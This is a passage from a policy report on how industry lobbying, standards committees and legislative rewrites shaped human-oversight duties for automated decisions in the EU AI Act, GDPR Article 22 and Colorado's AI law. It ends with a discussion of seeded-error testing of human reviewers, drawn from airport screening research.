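These totals don't show how much anyone spent opposing oversight duties. Anthropic's filing, for example, covers subjects including children's online safety, chip exports and the cost of electricity for data centers. In Colorado, some of the most detailed objections to the duty came from CCIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include many companies that would have to provide the reviews or sell the tools. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, overstated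 the case when he told reporters that all the money goes to opposing regulation.

### Relying on the industry's knowledge

Lobbyists also supply lawmakers with information. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about the industry's influence on American AI policy. Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems policymakers discuss, came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10 and control of information in 9. The experts worried mostly that regulatory capture would leave AI unregulated or weakly regulated, or make regulators favor some goals over others. Seventeen interviews can't establish how much influence the industry has, but they suggest that lobbying budgets reflect only part of it.

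In *AI Hype and the Capture of EU AI Regulation*, the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier (2026) calls one form of this influence "epistemic capture". When a subject seems technical, lawmakers look for scientific advice. Only a few companies can afford to build the largest AI models, so those companies know the most about the models, and they publish more research than universities can. Lawmakers then come to see the problem much as the companies do. Ruschemeier thinks this supports an "innovation narrative", in which AI means innovation, innovation is always good, and regulation gets in the way.

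Ruschemeier's essay describes how this could happen but doesn't measure how often it does. Lawmakers depend on companies for only some of the evidence on human oversight. Universities and hospitals ran most of the important experiments on automation bias, so lawmakers don't need company data to know that doctors follow bad automated advice. But they depend largely on Anthropic for detailed figures on how people answer an AI agent's permission requests. Those figures may well be right, but outsiders lack the usage data to check them.

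### The committee that writes the standards

The AI Act requires "effective" oversight and leaves much of the detail to technical standards. A provider that follows a Commission-approved standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act the standard covers. In 2023 the Commission asked two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on ten subjects, including human oversight. They gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21.

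It is hard to find out who sits on the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 members from what people had posted online for its report *Bias baked in* (2025). Companies and consultancies employed 55% of them, universities and think tanks 16%, and civil society groups 9%. The European Commission, however, cites a survey of the committee in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half.

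Neither count is very reliable. The first missed anyone who doesn't advertise their membership, and the second depended on who answered a questionnaire. Some "independent" experts could be consultants with corporate clients. The Commission has no official figures to check the counts against, because the membership list shows only which national standards body appointed each expert.

A head count may also understate the influence of large companies, which can join the national body of each country where they have a branch. Small firms and charities can't do this. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same manager. The EU pays some public-interest groups to take part, including about €1.37 million a year for a consumer organization and €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation,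 but those grants cover standards for every industry.

The Commission rejected a proposal to apply its own conflict-of-interest rules to the committee, because those rules would exclude the companies that build AI systems. That concern is reasonable, since people who have never built an override control could easily write an unworkable standard for one. But publishing the names of the experts' employers wouldn't exclude anybody. The Commission justifies not publishing them by citing the standards bodies' confidentiality rules and their commercial interest in the documents they sell.

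Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration. The Ombudsman's decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. The Ombudsman concluded that the Commission reviews the standards meaningfully before approving them and is working to involve more civil society groups. She still urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. The decision is about the Commission's conduct, so it doesn't settle whether companies dominate the drafting.

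Some limits on what a standard can achieve have little to do with who writes it. Under the Commission's checklist, requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. A standard on human oversight could therefore describe a good override button, but it probably couldn't limit how many files an agency gives each reviewer. The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to specify a process instead of an outcome, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. He added that many participants prefer best practice to enforceable requirements.

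The committee also missed its deadline of August 2025, and the delay became a reason to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Ruschemeier objects that this let private organizations hold up a law that elected bodies had passed, and gave companies more time without obligations. But nobody has shown that companies slowed the work on purpose. Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, blames disputes over working methods and participation, as well as the scale of the project, which involves hundreds of experts from 35 countries. Admitting more groups may make a committee fairer but also slower. When the Commission reviewed the drafts in February 2025, it also found problems with their level of detail and how they fitted together.

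In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up work on their standards. A small group of already active experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and the bodies would skip the final vote on a standard if its public consultation went well. Comments from that consultation would then be held for the next version, so a consumer group that reports a serious flaw may have to wait until then for a fix.

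The Commission approved the first standard a year later, in October 2026. As Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains, it covers companies' quality management systems, so it doesn't settle what makes oversight effective.

### Depending on investment

Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has a privileged position in any market economy. Voters punish governments for unemployment, but governments can't order companies to invest and hire, so they have to offer inducements, and they avoid policies that might discourage investment or hiring. In "The Market as Prison" (1982), Lindblom added that companies don't need to make threats. A manager who cancels a project because of a new rule is making an ordinary business decision, and lawmakers learn to expect it.

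The AI industry is now large enough that politicians have a reason to be careful about constraining it. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software was about 4% of the US economy in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. That figure overstates how much growth the country would lose without AI, because the category includes much more than AI and some of the equipment is imported. Furman also noted that interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower without the boom, which would have helped other industries. Even so, politicians who see the 92% figure may be wary of slowing that investment.

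Tax revenue and people's savings also depend on large technology companies. California's Legislative Analyst's Office has estimated that stock-based pay at a handful of these companies provides about a tenth of the income tax that employers withhold in the state. According to Infobae, Nvidia's market value rose from $1.2 trillion at the end of 2023 to nearly $6 trillion in the autumn of 2026. A fall in its share price would therefore hurt many people's pensions.

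In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down fully, among other safety duties. Governor Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but he also objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure and doesn't require a shutdown capability. This outcome fits Lindblom's argument if dependence on an industry makes laws milder without preventing them, but we would see the same outcome if Newsom simply thought SB 53 was the better bill.

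The threat of lost investment is a much weaker argument against human oversight duties than against rules on developing AI, such as state limits on training new models. The companies whose investment matters most build data centers and train models, while the insurers, employers and landlords that use AI would pay for most of the human reviewers. A landlord can't move a Denver apartment building to Texas to avoid Colorado's law. Oversight duties could still reduce demand for AI tools by making them more expensive to use, and a provider can withhold a product, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept a new model from the EU and cited unpredictable regulation.

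Lawmakers also worry about falling behind China. If American companies have to stop for human review and Chinese companies don't, the argument goes, China will pull ahead. This is a serious objection to a rule that slows research, but a weaker one to a rule that has someone check a refused loan. China's own privacy law lets people reject significant decisions that a company makes solely by automated means.

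### Governments as customers and sponsors

Governments also buy AI. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Dozens of AI-focused defense companies spent over $10 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, according to Defense Daily's *AI-Focused Defense Firms Increase Lobbying Expenditures by More Than 60 Percent*. Buying AI also gives governments power over companies, because they can demand good oversight as a condition of sale. But a strict oversight duty would require a government that plans to save money with AI to pay for its own reviewers. Colorado's law avoids this cost because it doesn't apply to state and local agencies.

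European governments are also investing in AI. A plan to build very large AI computing centers could receive up to €10 billion in EU and national money, according to the European Environmental Bureau's *No evidence of a scandal* (2026). Officials who have promised that such projects will succeed may be reluctant to support rules that could make the projects look less profitable.

The Commission has also appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, chair of the supervisory board of the engineering company Siemens, as its unpaid envoy for industrial AI. Siemens had lobbied to take machinery out of the AI Act's scope, according to UA.News' *EU Ombudsman investigates Siemens chair's appointment as AI envoy*. Four civil society groups allege a conflict of interest. The European Ombudsman is examining the allegation in *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026) but has not reached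 a finding. The Commission defends the appointment by saying that the envoy's report will be public.

### Why a human reviewer is a convenient compromise

Suppose a legislator hears that an AI system has been refusing valid benefit claims. The legislator could ban such systems, require the provider to prove its system is accurate, or require a person to review each refusal.

| Measure | Effect on the provider's sales | Who pays most of the cost | When the cost arrives |
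|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Ends them | The provider | At once |
| Proof of accuracy before sale | Delays them | The provider | Before the first sale |
| Human review | Mostly leaves them alone | The agency that uses the system | After it adopts the system, case by case |

Requiring human review has political advantages for lawmakers. They can tell voters that a person will make the final decision, without taking any product off the market. Unions may support the requirement because it protects jobs and professional judgment. If the requirement is vague, lawmakers can also leave the hardest questions to a regulator. If the reviews are worthless, that may take years to become clear, and the public may blame the reviewers.

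This explanation is inferred from lawmakers' incentives, since they seldom say they chose a measure because its drawbacks would come later. Most of the laws and bills in Green's survey fell into the least demanding group, which is consistent with the explanation. But human review also appeals to people with no interest in protecting the industry. Banning a useful system would give up its benefits. Nobody can prove that a hiring tool is accurate if there's no agreement on who should have got the job, but a reviewer can at least listen to the applicant.

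Companies do not welcome every duty of this kind, as the fight over Colorado's rules shows. They may prefer such a duty to a ban but still try to make it as light as possible.

### Washington against the states

American companies can also ask Congress to override, or pre-empt, state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years, including laws on automated decisions. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this moratorium. The senators were less united than the vote suggests, because many gave up on the moratorium only after a compromise collapsed.

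In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His executive order also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered onerous, and it criticized Colorado's original act by name. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and Illinois passed its AI safety law seven months after the order.

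Supporters of pre-emption reasonably argue that a single national law would spare employers from following different rules in each state. Colorado and California define a covered decision so differently that an employer might need two sets of procedures for the same hiring tool, and fifty states could produce many more. But the moratorium would have removed the state rules without putting a national duty in their place.

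The administration has since turned to voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). According to Infobae, they promised internal controls, board supervision and outside audits, and Trump called the agreement morally binding. Reuters reported in December that the companies had until the end of the year to hire auditors.

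A voluntary agreement is quicker to make than a law, and companies may keep their promises to avoid embarrassment or stricter rules later. But these promises are only moral obligations, so a company that breaks one doesn't owe a fine.

### Lawmakers' own reasons

Some lawmakers hesitate because strict oversight could do harm. A law requiring two people to read every scan would have erased most of the time AI saved in the Swedish breast screening trial. In a country short of radiologists, the extra readings could make other patients wait longer.

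Compliance costs also weigh more heavily on small companies. If documents, training and legal advice cost $100,000 a year, a company with $2 million in revenue spends 5% of it, while a company with $2 billion spends 0.005%. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) warn in *Making digital regulation work* that the AI Act's technical standards could keep start-ups out of the market. Kilian runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of an industry association, and Jäck works for an institute linked to a venture capital firm, so they have an interest in the outcome, but the cost calculation above doesn't rely on their claims.

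For the same reason, a large company may sometimes prefer strict rules. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that established firms often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Weakening a law therefore doesn't always help the biggest companies.

A careful legislator might also conclude from research on automation bias that a human reviewer would catch few errors. That is a good reason to hesitate over a vague duty of human review, but not to leave the system unchecked. This concern is less likely to motivate lawmakers who cite the burden on companies but never propose an alternative.

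### Where the industry loses

Money and investment don't decide everything, since the Senate dropped the moratorium and Illinois required outside audits. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper offers one explanation for such defeats in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), where he argues that business gets its way most easily when voters aren't paying attention. Lawmakers defer to the people who seem to understand technical subjects, but once a subject becomes prominent, politicians have more to gain from opposing an unpopular industry.

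AI became a prominent issue in the November 2026 elections, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. Candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), in the publication Transformer, says that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and groups favoring AI safety did well. It also says that AI probably decided few races beyond some local ones, so the results don't prove that voters rejected the industry's candidates because of AI. The article considers strong AI legislation much more likely than before, although President Trump would still have to sign it.

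Public attention to AI may help oversight duties less than it helps other AI laws. Voters can easily form an opinion about a chatbot that befriends children, but few will ever hear that California changed "substantially facilitates" to "substantially replaces", or that Colorado redefined what counts as a negligible factor. Those definitions determine whether a rejected applicant can ask for a human. Companies can still get the wording they want from a regulator or a standards committee after losing a national argument about AI.

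## How were the laws in Brussels and Colorado delayed and narrowed?

The European Union and Colorado each passed a broad AI law in 2024 and rewrote it in 2026, before its main duties took effect. Companies had pressed for changes in both places, but lawmakers had other reasons to act, including missing technical standards in Europe and a lawsuit in Colorado. European lawmakers also rejected some of the proposed cuts.

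### The AI omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed two packages of amendments. The Digital Omnibus on AI would change the AI Act, while the Digital Omnibus would change the GDPR and other laws on data. Both were part of a campaign to cut red tape for companies by at least 25%, and by 35% for smaller firms, according to Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act*.

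The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, then had to agree on a text. They put the AI package first because many of the duties for high-risk AI systems, including human oversight, were due to start on 2 August 2026. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) reports that negotiators met on 6 May and that the governments' ambassadors confirmed the deal a week later. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 came into force on 27 July, six days before the duties were due to start.

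The EU's AI Omnibus postponed the duties until 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay was meant to give businesses time to apply standards, guidelines and assessment procedures, many of which were unfinished.

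Parliament and the Council didn't accept everything the Commission had proposed.

| What the Commission proposed | What Parliament and the Council decided |
|---|---|
| Start the high-risk duties once standards are ready, and in December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest | Dropped the link to standards and fixed the latest dates |
| Stop registering systems that their providers judge not to be high-risk | Refused, but simplified the registration |
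| Free companies from the duty to ensure that their staff understand AI | Kept a weaker duty to support staff in learning about it |
| Let deployers as well as providers use sensitive personal data to look for bias | Agreed, under strict conditions |

Fixing the dates helped both sides. As Paul Weiss points out, businesses can now plan, but the duties will start even if the standards aren't ready. The duties could have started sooner under the Commission's version, but probably not much sooner, because the Commission approved the first standard only in October 2026.

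Machinery makers did better, because the AI Act will no longer apply to machinery directly, a change Siemens had lobbied for. Instead, the Commission must write separate safety requirements for AI in machines by August 2028. It can also lift the Act's high-risk requirements for other products if the laws on those products already give equivalent protection.

Industry groups had argued that a product with its own safety law shouldn't need to satisfy a second one. Michael McNamara, Parliament's lead negotiator, told Soares that overlapping rules can be hard for companies to manage, but warned that moving AI rules into product laws could delay standards in those sectors. Whether a factory robot still needs effective human oversight will depend on what the Commission writes.

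### Systems already on the market

Under Article 111 of the AI Act, a high-risk system that is already on the market when the duties start has to comply only if it later changes significantly. If one company launches a tool for ranking job applicants in November 2027 and a competitor launches a nearly identical one in January 2028, only the competitor has to design its tool so that people can oversee it. The first company could still be exempt in 2035 if it hasn't significantly changed its tool.

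Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, told Soares that a hiring system, for example, could stay outside it "indefinitely". Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the provision a loophole and warned that it encourages companies to launch their riskiest systems early, because those systems would otherwise face the most duties. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by the end of 2030, so the housing agency in the earlier examples could use an exempt system for about three years, while a private employer could use one for much longer.

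The exemption was in the original Act, and there is a fair reason for it. Without it, a company that had sold a product lawfully would have to rebuild or withdraw it. But by postponing the duties for hiring tools and similar systems, lawmakers gave companies another 16 months to launch systems that would be exempt.

It's hard to say how large the gap will be. AI is improving so fast that few companies will want to sell a 2027 hiring tool unchanged in 2035, and replacing the model inside it would probably count as a significant change. A credit-scoring formula might stay unchanged for much longer. Providers will also have a reason to describe updates as minor, or to put off improvements that would bring a system under the Act. The critics predicted a rush to market, but nobody has yet shown that one is happening.

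Lawmakers could have avoided most of this by postponing the duties but exempting only systems launched before August 2026. A company that launched a hiring tool in 2027 would then have had until December of that year to make it comply. The missing standards are a good reason to delay the duties, but not to enlarge a permanent exemption.

### The proposal to loosen Article 22

The other package would amend Article 22 of the GDPR, including its exception for solely automated decisions necessary for a contract. If a bank's software refuses a loan by itself, the applicant can argue that automating the decision wasn't necessary, since a loan officer could have made it.

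The Commission wanted to remove that argument. Its wording, which appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), would have allowed the exception "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". The Commission's wording would also have replaced a person's right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may make them.

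The Commission said it wanted to make the law more certain, and the current wording does need clarifying. A person could make almost any decision if a company hired enough staff, so on a strict reading the exception would hardly ever apply. But EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, warned in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that automated decisions could become the default in employment and credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality. EDRi's policy officer, Domínguez de Olazábal, added in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (2026) that a company might justify automation simply by building its business around it.

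The proposal did not change the paragraph that lets people demand human intervention after an automated decision based on a contract. In practice, it would therefore have let more companies replace a person who checks every decision with one who checks only the decisions that people challenge.

The governments in the Council changed their position more than once.

- **February 2026.** The Council's first compromise draft removed the change. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) welcomed this, but still wanted lawmakers to reject the whole package.
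- **April.** Several governments asked for a new text on Article 22, and the Council's presidency brought the change back in a weaker form. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explains that the article would keep the existing right and its exceptions. The point about contracts moved to a recital, part of the law's explanatory preamble.
- **June.** The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) left the April version unchanged. It also recorded that many governments were unhappy that the package had no impact assessment.
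- **October.** The Council agreed its negotiating position on the whole package on the 21st.

Recitals aren't binding by themselves, but judges use them to interpret the articles. Under the April version, a bank could still argue that automation was necessary even though a loan officer could have made the decision, but it would be less sure of winning.

Published summaries of the October position, such as the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026), don't mention Article 22. The June draft is the best guide to what the governments want, but it isn't very reliable. It also left out a proposed article that would make it easier to use personal data for AI, and that article was back by October, as the privacy group noyb complained in *AI* (2026).

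Negotiations can't begin until Parliament adopts a position, which it had not done by late November, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) reports noyb's view that Parliament is likely to split, with most members of the center-right European People's Party leaning towards looser digital rules, the center-left defending the current ones, and far-right groups increasingly opposing the proposals. Until the EU passes an amendment, the present Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling on credit scores apply.

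### Colorado's first law

Colorado's 2024 law required developers and deployers of AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent unlawful discrimination resulting from the use of those systems. It also required deployers to run risk management programs and carry out impact assessments.

When Governor Jared Polis signed the law, he objected to its "complex compliance regime" and asked legislators to reduce the burden, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). He soon set up a working group to propose revisions.

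Colorado's legislators took two years to agree on changes to the law. Attempts to amend it failed in the regular session of 2025, and Governor Polis called a special session that August, partly to try again. Legislators still couldn't agree on the substance, so they only postponed the law's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

Polis also supported the proposed ten-year federal moratorium, which would have blocked much of the Colorado law he had signed. Phil Weiser, the state attorney general who would have to enforce the law, was one of 40 attorneys general who opposed the moratorium, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). EPIC is a privacy group that wanted to keep strong state rules.

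### xAI's lawsuit and the pause in enforcement

In April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to stop Colorado from enforcing the law. It argued that parts of the law violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and objected particularly to the requirements on algorithmic discrimination. The US Justice Department asked to join the case.

Weiser and xAI then jointly asked the court for a pause, and the court ordered Weiser not to enforce the law until 14 days after it ruled on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The order also covered any law that replaced the 2024 act in the same legislative session, which included the new law that legislators had not yet passed. The order still restricted enforcement in November.

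Even after those 14 days are over, the order bars Weiser from acting on any violation that happened before they ended. Suppose the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, an employer ignores a request for human review later that month, and the court rules on 1 March. Weiser could not act against the employer even after 15 March. Unless the court changes the order, a company that breaks the new law in its first weeks may never face a penalty.

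### The replacement

Polis signed the new law, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, after both chambers had passed it by large majorities. Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez sponsored both the old law and the new one. He called the first "pretty aggressive" and said he had perhaps been ahead of his time, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). He brought more interested groups into the discussions for the second.

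| Duty | What happened to it in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Dropped |
| Run a risk management program | Dropped |
| Assess the system's impact | Dropped |
| Report to the attorney general | Dropped |
| Notify people about the system and explain adverse decisions | Kept, in a new form |
| Let people correct inaccurate personal data | Kept |
| Offer human review after an adverse decision | Kept, but the condition changed from "technically feasible" to "commercially reasonable" |

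The change in the last row could matter a lot. Having a person read a file is nearly always technically feasible, so a company would have struggled to use the old condition as an excuse. Under the new condition, it can argue that human review costs too much.

Many organizations are also largely or partly exempt. The law generally treats insurers as complying if they are subject to Colorado's separate law on algorithms, and it leaves out most of what hospitals and other health care organizations do. EPIC complains that insurance and health care are among the industries most likely to use automated decisions.

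### Why did human review survive?

Legislators probably kept human review and dropped the heavier duties partly because review costs little, though they didn't explain their choice. Suppose a lender turns down 10,000 loan applications a year and 5% of the applicants ask for a review, the same share of patients that Cigna expected to appeal. If each review takes 20 minutes, the lender needs about 167 hours of staff time a year, compared with more than 3,300 hours to review every refusal. An impact assessment costs money even if nobody complains.

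Human review was also less vulnerable to xAI's lawsuit. A court might have struck down a duty to prevent discrimination as unconstitutional, but a requirement that someone reread an application is harder to challenge on those grounds. Human review is also easier to explain to voters than a risk management program.

Yet the duty that legislators kept does little to prevent discrimination, the main aim of the 2024 law. At the signing, Senate President James Coleman said he had applied for a job under the name Rashad and heard nothing, then applied two weeks later as James and got it. He could see the problem only by comparing the two applications.

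A reviewer who rereads Rashad's application sees only one file and can probably find a plausible reason to reject it. An impact assessment could compare how the system scores hundreds of similar applicants with different names. Researchers used much the same method to expose the hospital algorithm that selected too few Black patients.

A rejected applicant in Colorado can still sue under the state's discrimination laws. But they are now less likely to find evidence, because the employer no longer has to look for a pattern of discrimination or report one to the attorney general.

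### Was it regulatory capture?

Policy in both Brussels and Colorado clearly shifted towards what the industry wanted, which meets one part of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. It is harder to establish what the public interest was, because a duty that companies can't yet carry out wouldn't protect anyone even if it were in force.

There is some evidence that industry influenced the Commission in Brussels while it was preparing its proposals. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl describe a consultation event whose organizers used online polls to ask which provisions were "unnecessarily burdensome and costly for industry". Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory told Soares that one consultation had only 11 or 12 participants, all but one from industry. Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying, so they are not neutral sources, but a poll with that question was likely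 to produce a list of rules to weaken, whatever the organizers intended.

The industry's influence had limits, though, since Parliament and the Council kept the registration requirement. The law firm Paul Weiss thought the final changes were more modest than some businesses may have hoped.

The missing standards explain the delay to the AI Act well. A company that has to prove in August that its system allows effective oversight needs to know what "effective" means, and the committee writing the standards was already late. The missing standards don't explain the machinery exception or the attempt to end registration, because neither depended on a standard. Lawmakers may have enlarged the exemption in Article 111 without thinking much about it, since it was already in the Act. But critics had pointed out the problem by April, so it was at least a known side effect by the final vote.

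Missing standards can't explain the proposal on Article 22, because the GDPR has applied since 2018 without them. The unclear meaning of "necessary" is a better explanation. But if the Commission had only wanted to clarify the word, it could also have done so in favor of applicants, for instance by requiring a company to show why human review was impractical.

In Colorado, the lawsuit came too late to have started the rewriting. Polis had asked for changes two years earlier, and the court order already anticipated a new law. The suit may still have influenced what legislators removed. It focused on algorithmic discrimination, which the duty of care, the risk programs and the impact assessments were all meant to prevent. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says both the lawsuit and "extensive pushback by industry" added to the pressure for a new law.

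The 2024 law also had faults, as even its sponsor came to accept. But legislators could have dealt with its complexity by simplifying the impact assessments or exempting small companies from them. Instead, they removed the assessments for everyone. Complexity doesn't fully explain Governor Polis's position either, because he supported a moratorium that would have stopped Colorado from enforcing even a well-drafted law of this kind. This suggests that he objected to state regulation of AI more generally. It's unclear from the public record whether he reached that view himself or companies persuaded him.

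## What would make an oversight duty harder to game?

Colorado's legislators kept human review and dropped the impact assessments, so the law now depends heavily on reviews that a company could fake. Lawmakers can make faking harder in several ways. The value of each depends on what an inspector could check, how a company could get around it, and what it would cost companies that comply in good faith.

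### Planting known errors

A seeded error test slips known errors into a reviewer's caseload and counts how many the reviewer catches. Unlike a training certificate or an override button, it measures whether the review works. The ICO suggests a related exercise it calls mystery shopping, in which an organization deliberately gives its reviewers misleading information.

Airports have the most experience with such tests. Their X-ray systems typically add a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scans of between 1% and 4% of passengers' bags. When a screener reports something suspicious, the system shows whether it had added the item. The EU requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold.

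*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyzed almost 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years. To find out whether screeners' scores on these images reflected an ability to find real weapons, the study compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through the checkpoint. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of passing a covert test.

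The scores were therefore a reasonable guide to which screeners were good at the job, but a worse guide to how many real threats they would find, because screeners caught 79% of the items in the covert tests and a higher share of the planted images. Some planted images look artificial, and screeners in an earlier study considered about a third of them unrealistic. Scores also rose over the four years, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the screeners had improved or had learned to recognize the images.

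The housing agency could run a similar test by adding invented claims with wrong scores to its officials' queues. Suppose an official catches 40 out of 50. The measured detection rate is 80%, but the official may have been lucky or unlucky with those 50. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives a range of plausible values for the true rate:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

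Here *p* is the share of seeded errors caught, *n* is the number of seeded errors, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 50, the range is about 67% to 89%. If the law required a detection rate of 75%, the agency couldn't say with confidence whether this official had met it.

More seeded errors narrow the range, but collecting them takes time. The last column is for an official assumed to handle 200 files a day, 2% of which contain a seeded error.

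| Seeded errors caught | 95% interval for the detection rate | Working days needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 58% to 92% | 5 |
| 40 of 50 | 67% to 89% | 13 |
| 160 of 200 | 74% to 85% | 50 |
| 400 of 500 | 76% to 83% | 125 |

Someone who reviews 20 appeals a week would need more than two years to see 50 seeded errors if they were seeded at the same rate. Seeded tests therefore suit offices that handle many similar cases.

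The test also has to include decisions known to be correct, or an official could get a perfect score by overriding everything. If the system is wrong 5% of the time and an official catches 80% of its errors, the official breaks even at a false override rate of 4.2%. The agency would need about 70 correct cases to be 95% confident that the official was below that rate, even if the official overrode none of them. The airport study had no usable data on false alarms, so it can't show whether the best-scoring screeners were also stopping too many harmless bags.

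A law should probably base penalties on the agency's results rather than on each official's. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the differences between screeners' scores that reflects real differences in ability rather than chance. Reaching 70%, which is enough for comparing groups, took 93 planted images per screener in the first six months and 189 in the last six. They recommend at least 80%, and ideally over 90%, before a score has consequences for an individual. In the last six months, 90% would have taken 728 images per screener, more than any screener saw. An agency with 20 officials can pool their results and learn how well its review works long before it has enough data on any one official to penalize that person fairly.

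A company could game the test by planting obvious errors or by telling its reviewers what to look for. Someone else should therefore write the test cases and keep replacing them. There is a precedent at British airports, where the defense contractor QinetiQ creates and manages the planted images for cabin baggage, according to its *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*. Writing realistic benefit claims would cost more than reusing a picture of a knife, because each claim needs a consistent set of payslips, letters and bank statements.

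Seeded tests also cover only errors that somebody thought to plant, in cases with a clear right answer. An employer could swap two applicants' work histories and see whether the recruiter notices, but it can't plant a "wrong" choice between two good applicants. The test also wouldn't reveal a pattern of discrimination that is visible only across many files.

### When a measure becomes a target

Override rates and review times are much easier to collect than seeded test results, so a regulator may want to set targets for them. Suppose a law requires reviewers to override at least 5% of decisions to prove that they aren't rubber-stamping. If the system gets 10 of 1,000 decisions wrong, a perfect reviewer corrects those 10 and then has to overturn 40 correct ones to reach the target, which raises the number of wrong decisions from 10 to 40.

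A maximum override rate, which a manager might set to keep decisions consistent, can prevent reviewers from correcting errors. If the system gets 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong and reviewers may override only 20, at least 80 errors will remain, however good the reviewers are.

A very short review time can show that an official didn't properly review a case, but a long one doesn't prove the review was careful, since the official can leave a file open without reading it. Both measures work better as reasons for an inspector to look at the files. A regulator should also avoid publishing the exact threshold for an inspection, because companies would then aim to stay just within it.

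Seeded tests can be gamed too. Some airports reward or penalize screeners for their scores, which gives screeners a reason to learn the planted images. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images once the average score approaches 90%. Even then, they don't consider planted images a substitute for covert tests. Screeners who encounter only planted threats may assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that no image was planted.

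### What American bills require of the reviewer

Lawmakers can also change how the review works. Khan sorts American bills on human review into four types, which the table lists from the weakest reviewer role to the strongest.

| Type | What it requires | Examples and their status |
|---|---|---|
| Simple human review | A person takes some part in the decision | Virginia's HB 1642 on criminal justice and Kentucky's SB 4 on public agencies became law in 2025 |
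| Worker in command | The reviewer can reject, change or override the output | California's AB 2575 on health care was vetoed in 2026; California's SB 1011 on power grids and the federal Right to Override Act on health care were bills when Khan wrote in August 2026 |
| More weight for the worker's evaluation | The reviewer considers evidence beyond the output | California's SB 947 on dismissals became law in September 2026 in a weaker form; Khan lists Washington's SB 5956 on school discipline as a bill |
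| Protected tasks and decisions | AI may not perform the task or make the decision | Texas's SB 815 on health insurance became law in 2025; Khan lists Illinois's SB 3702 on nursing as a bill |

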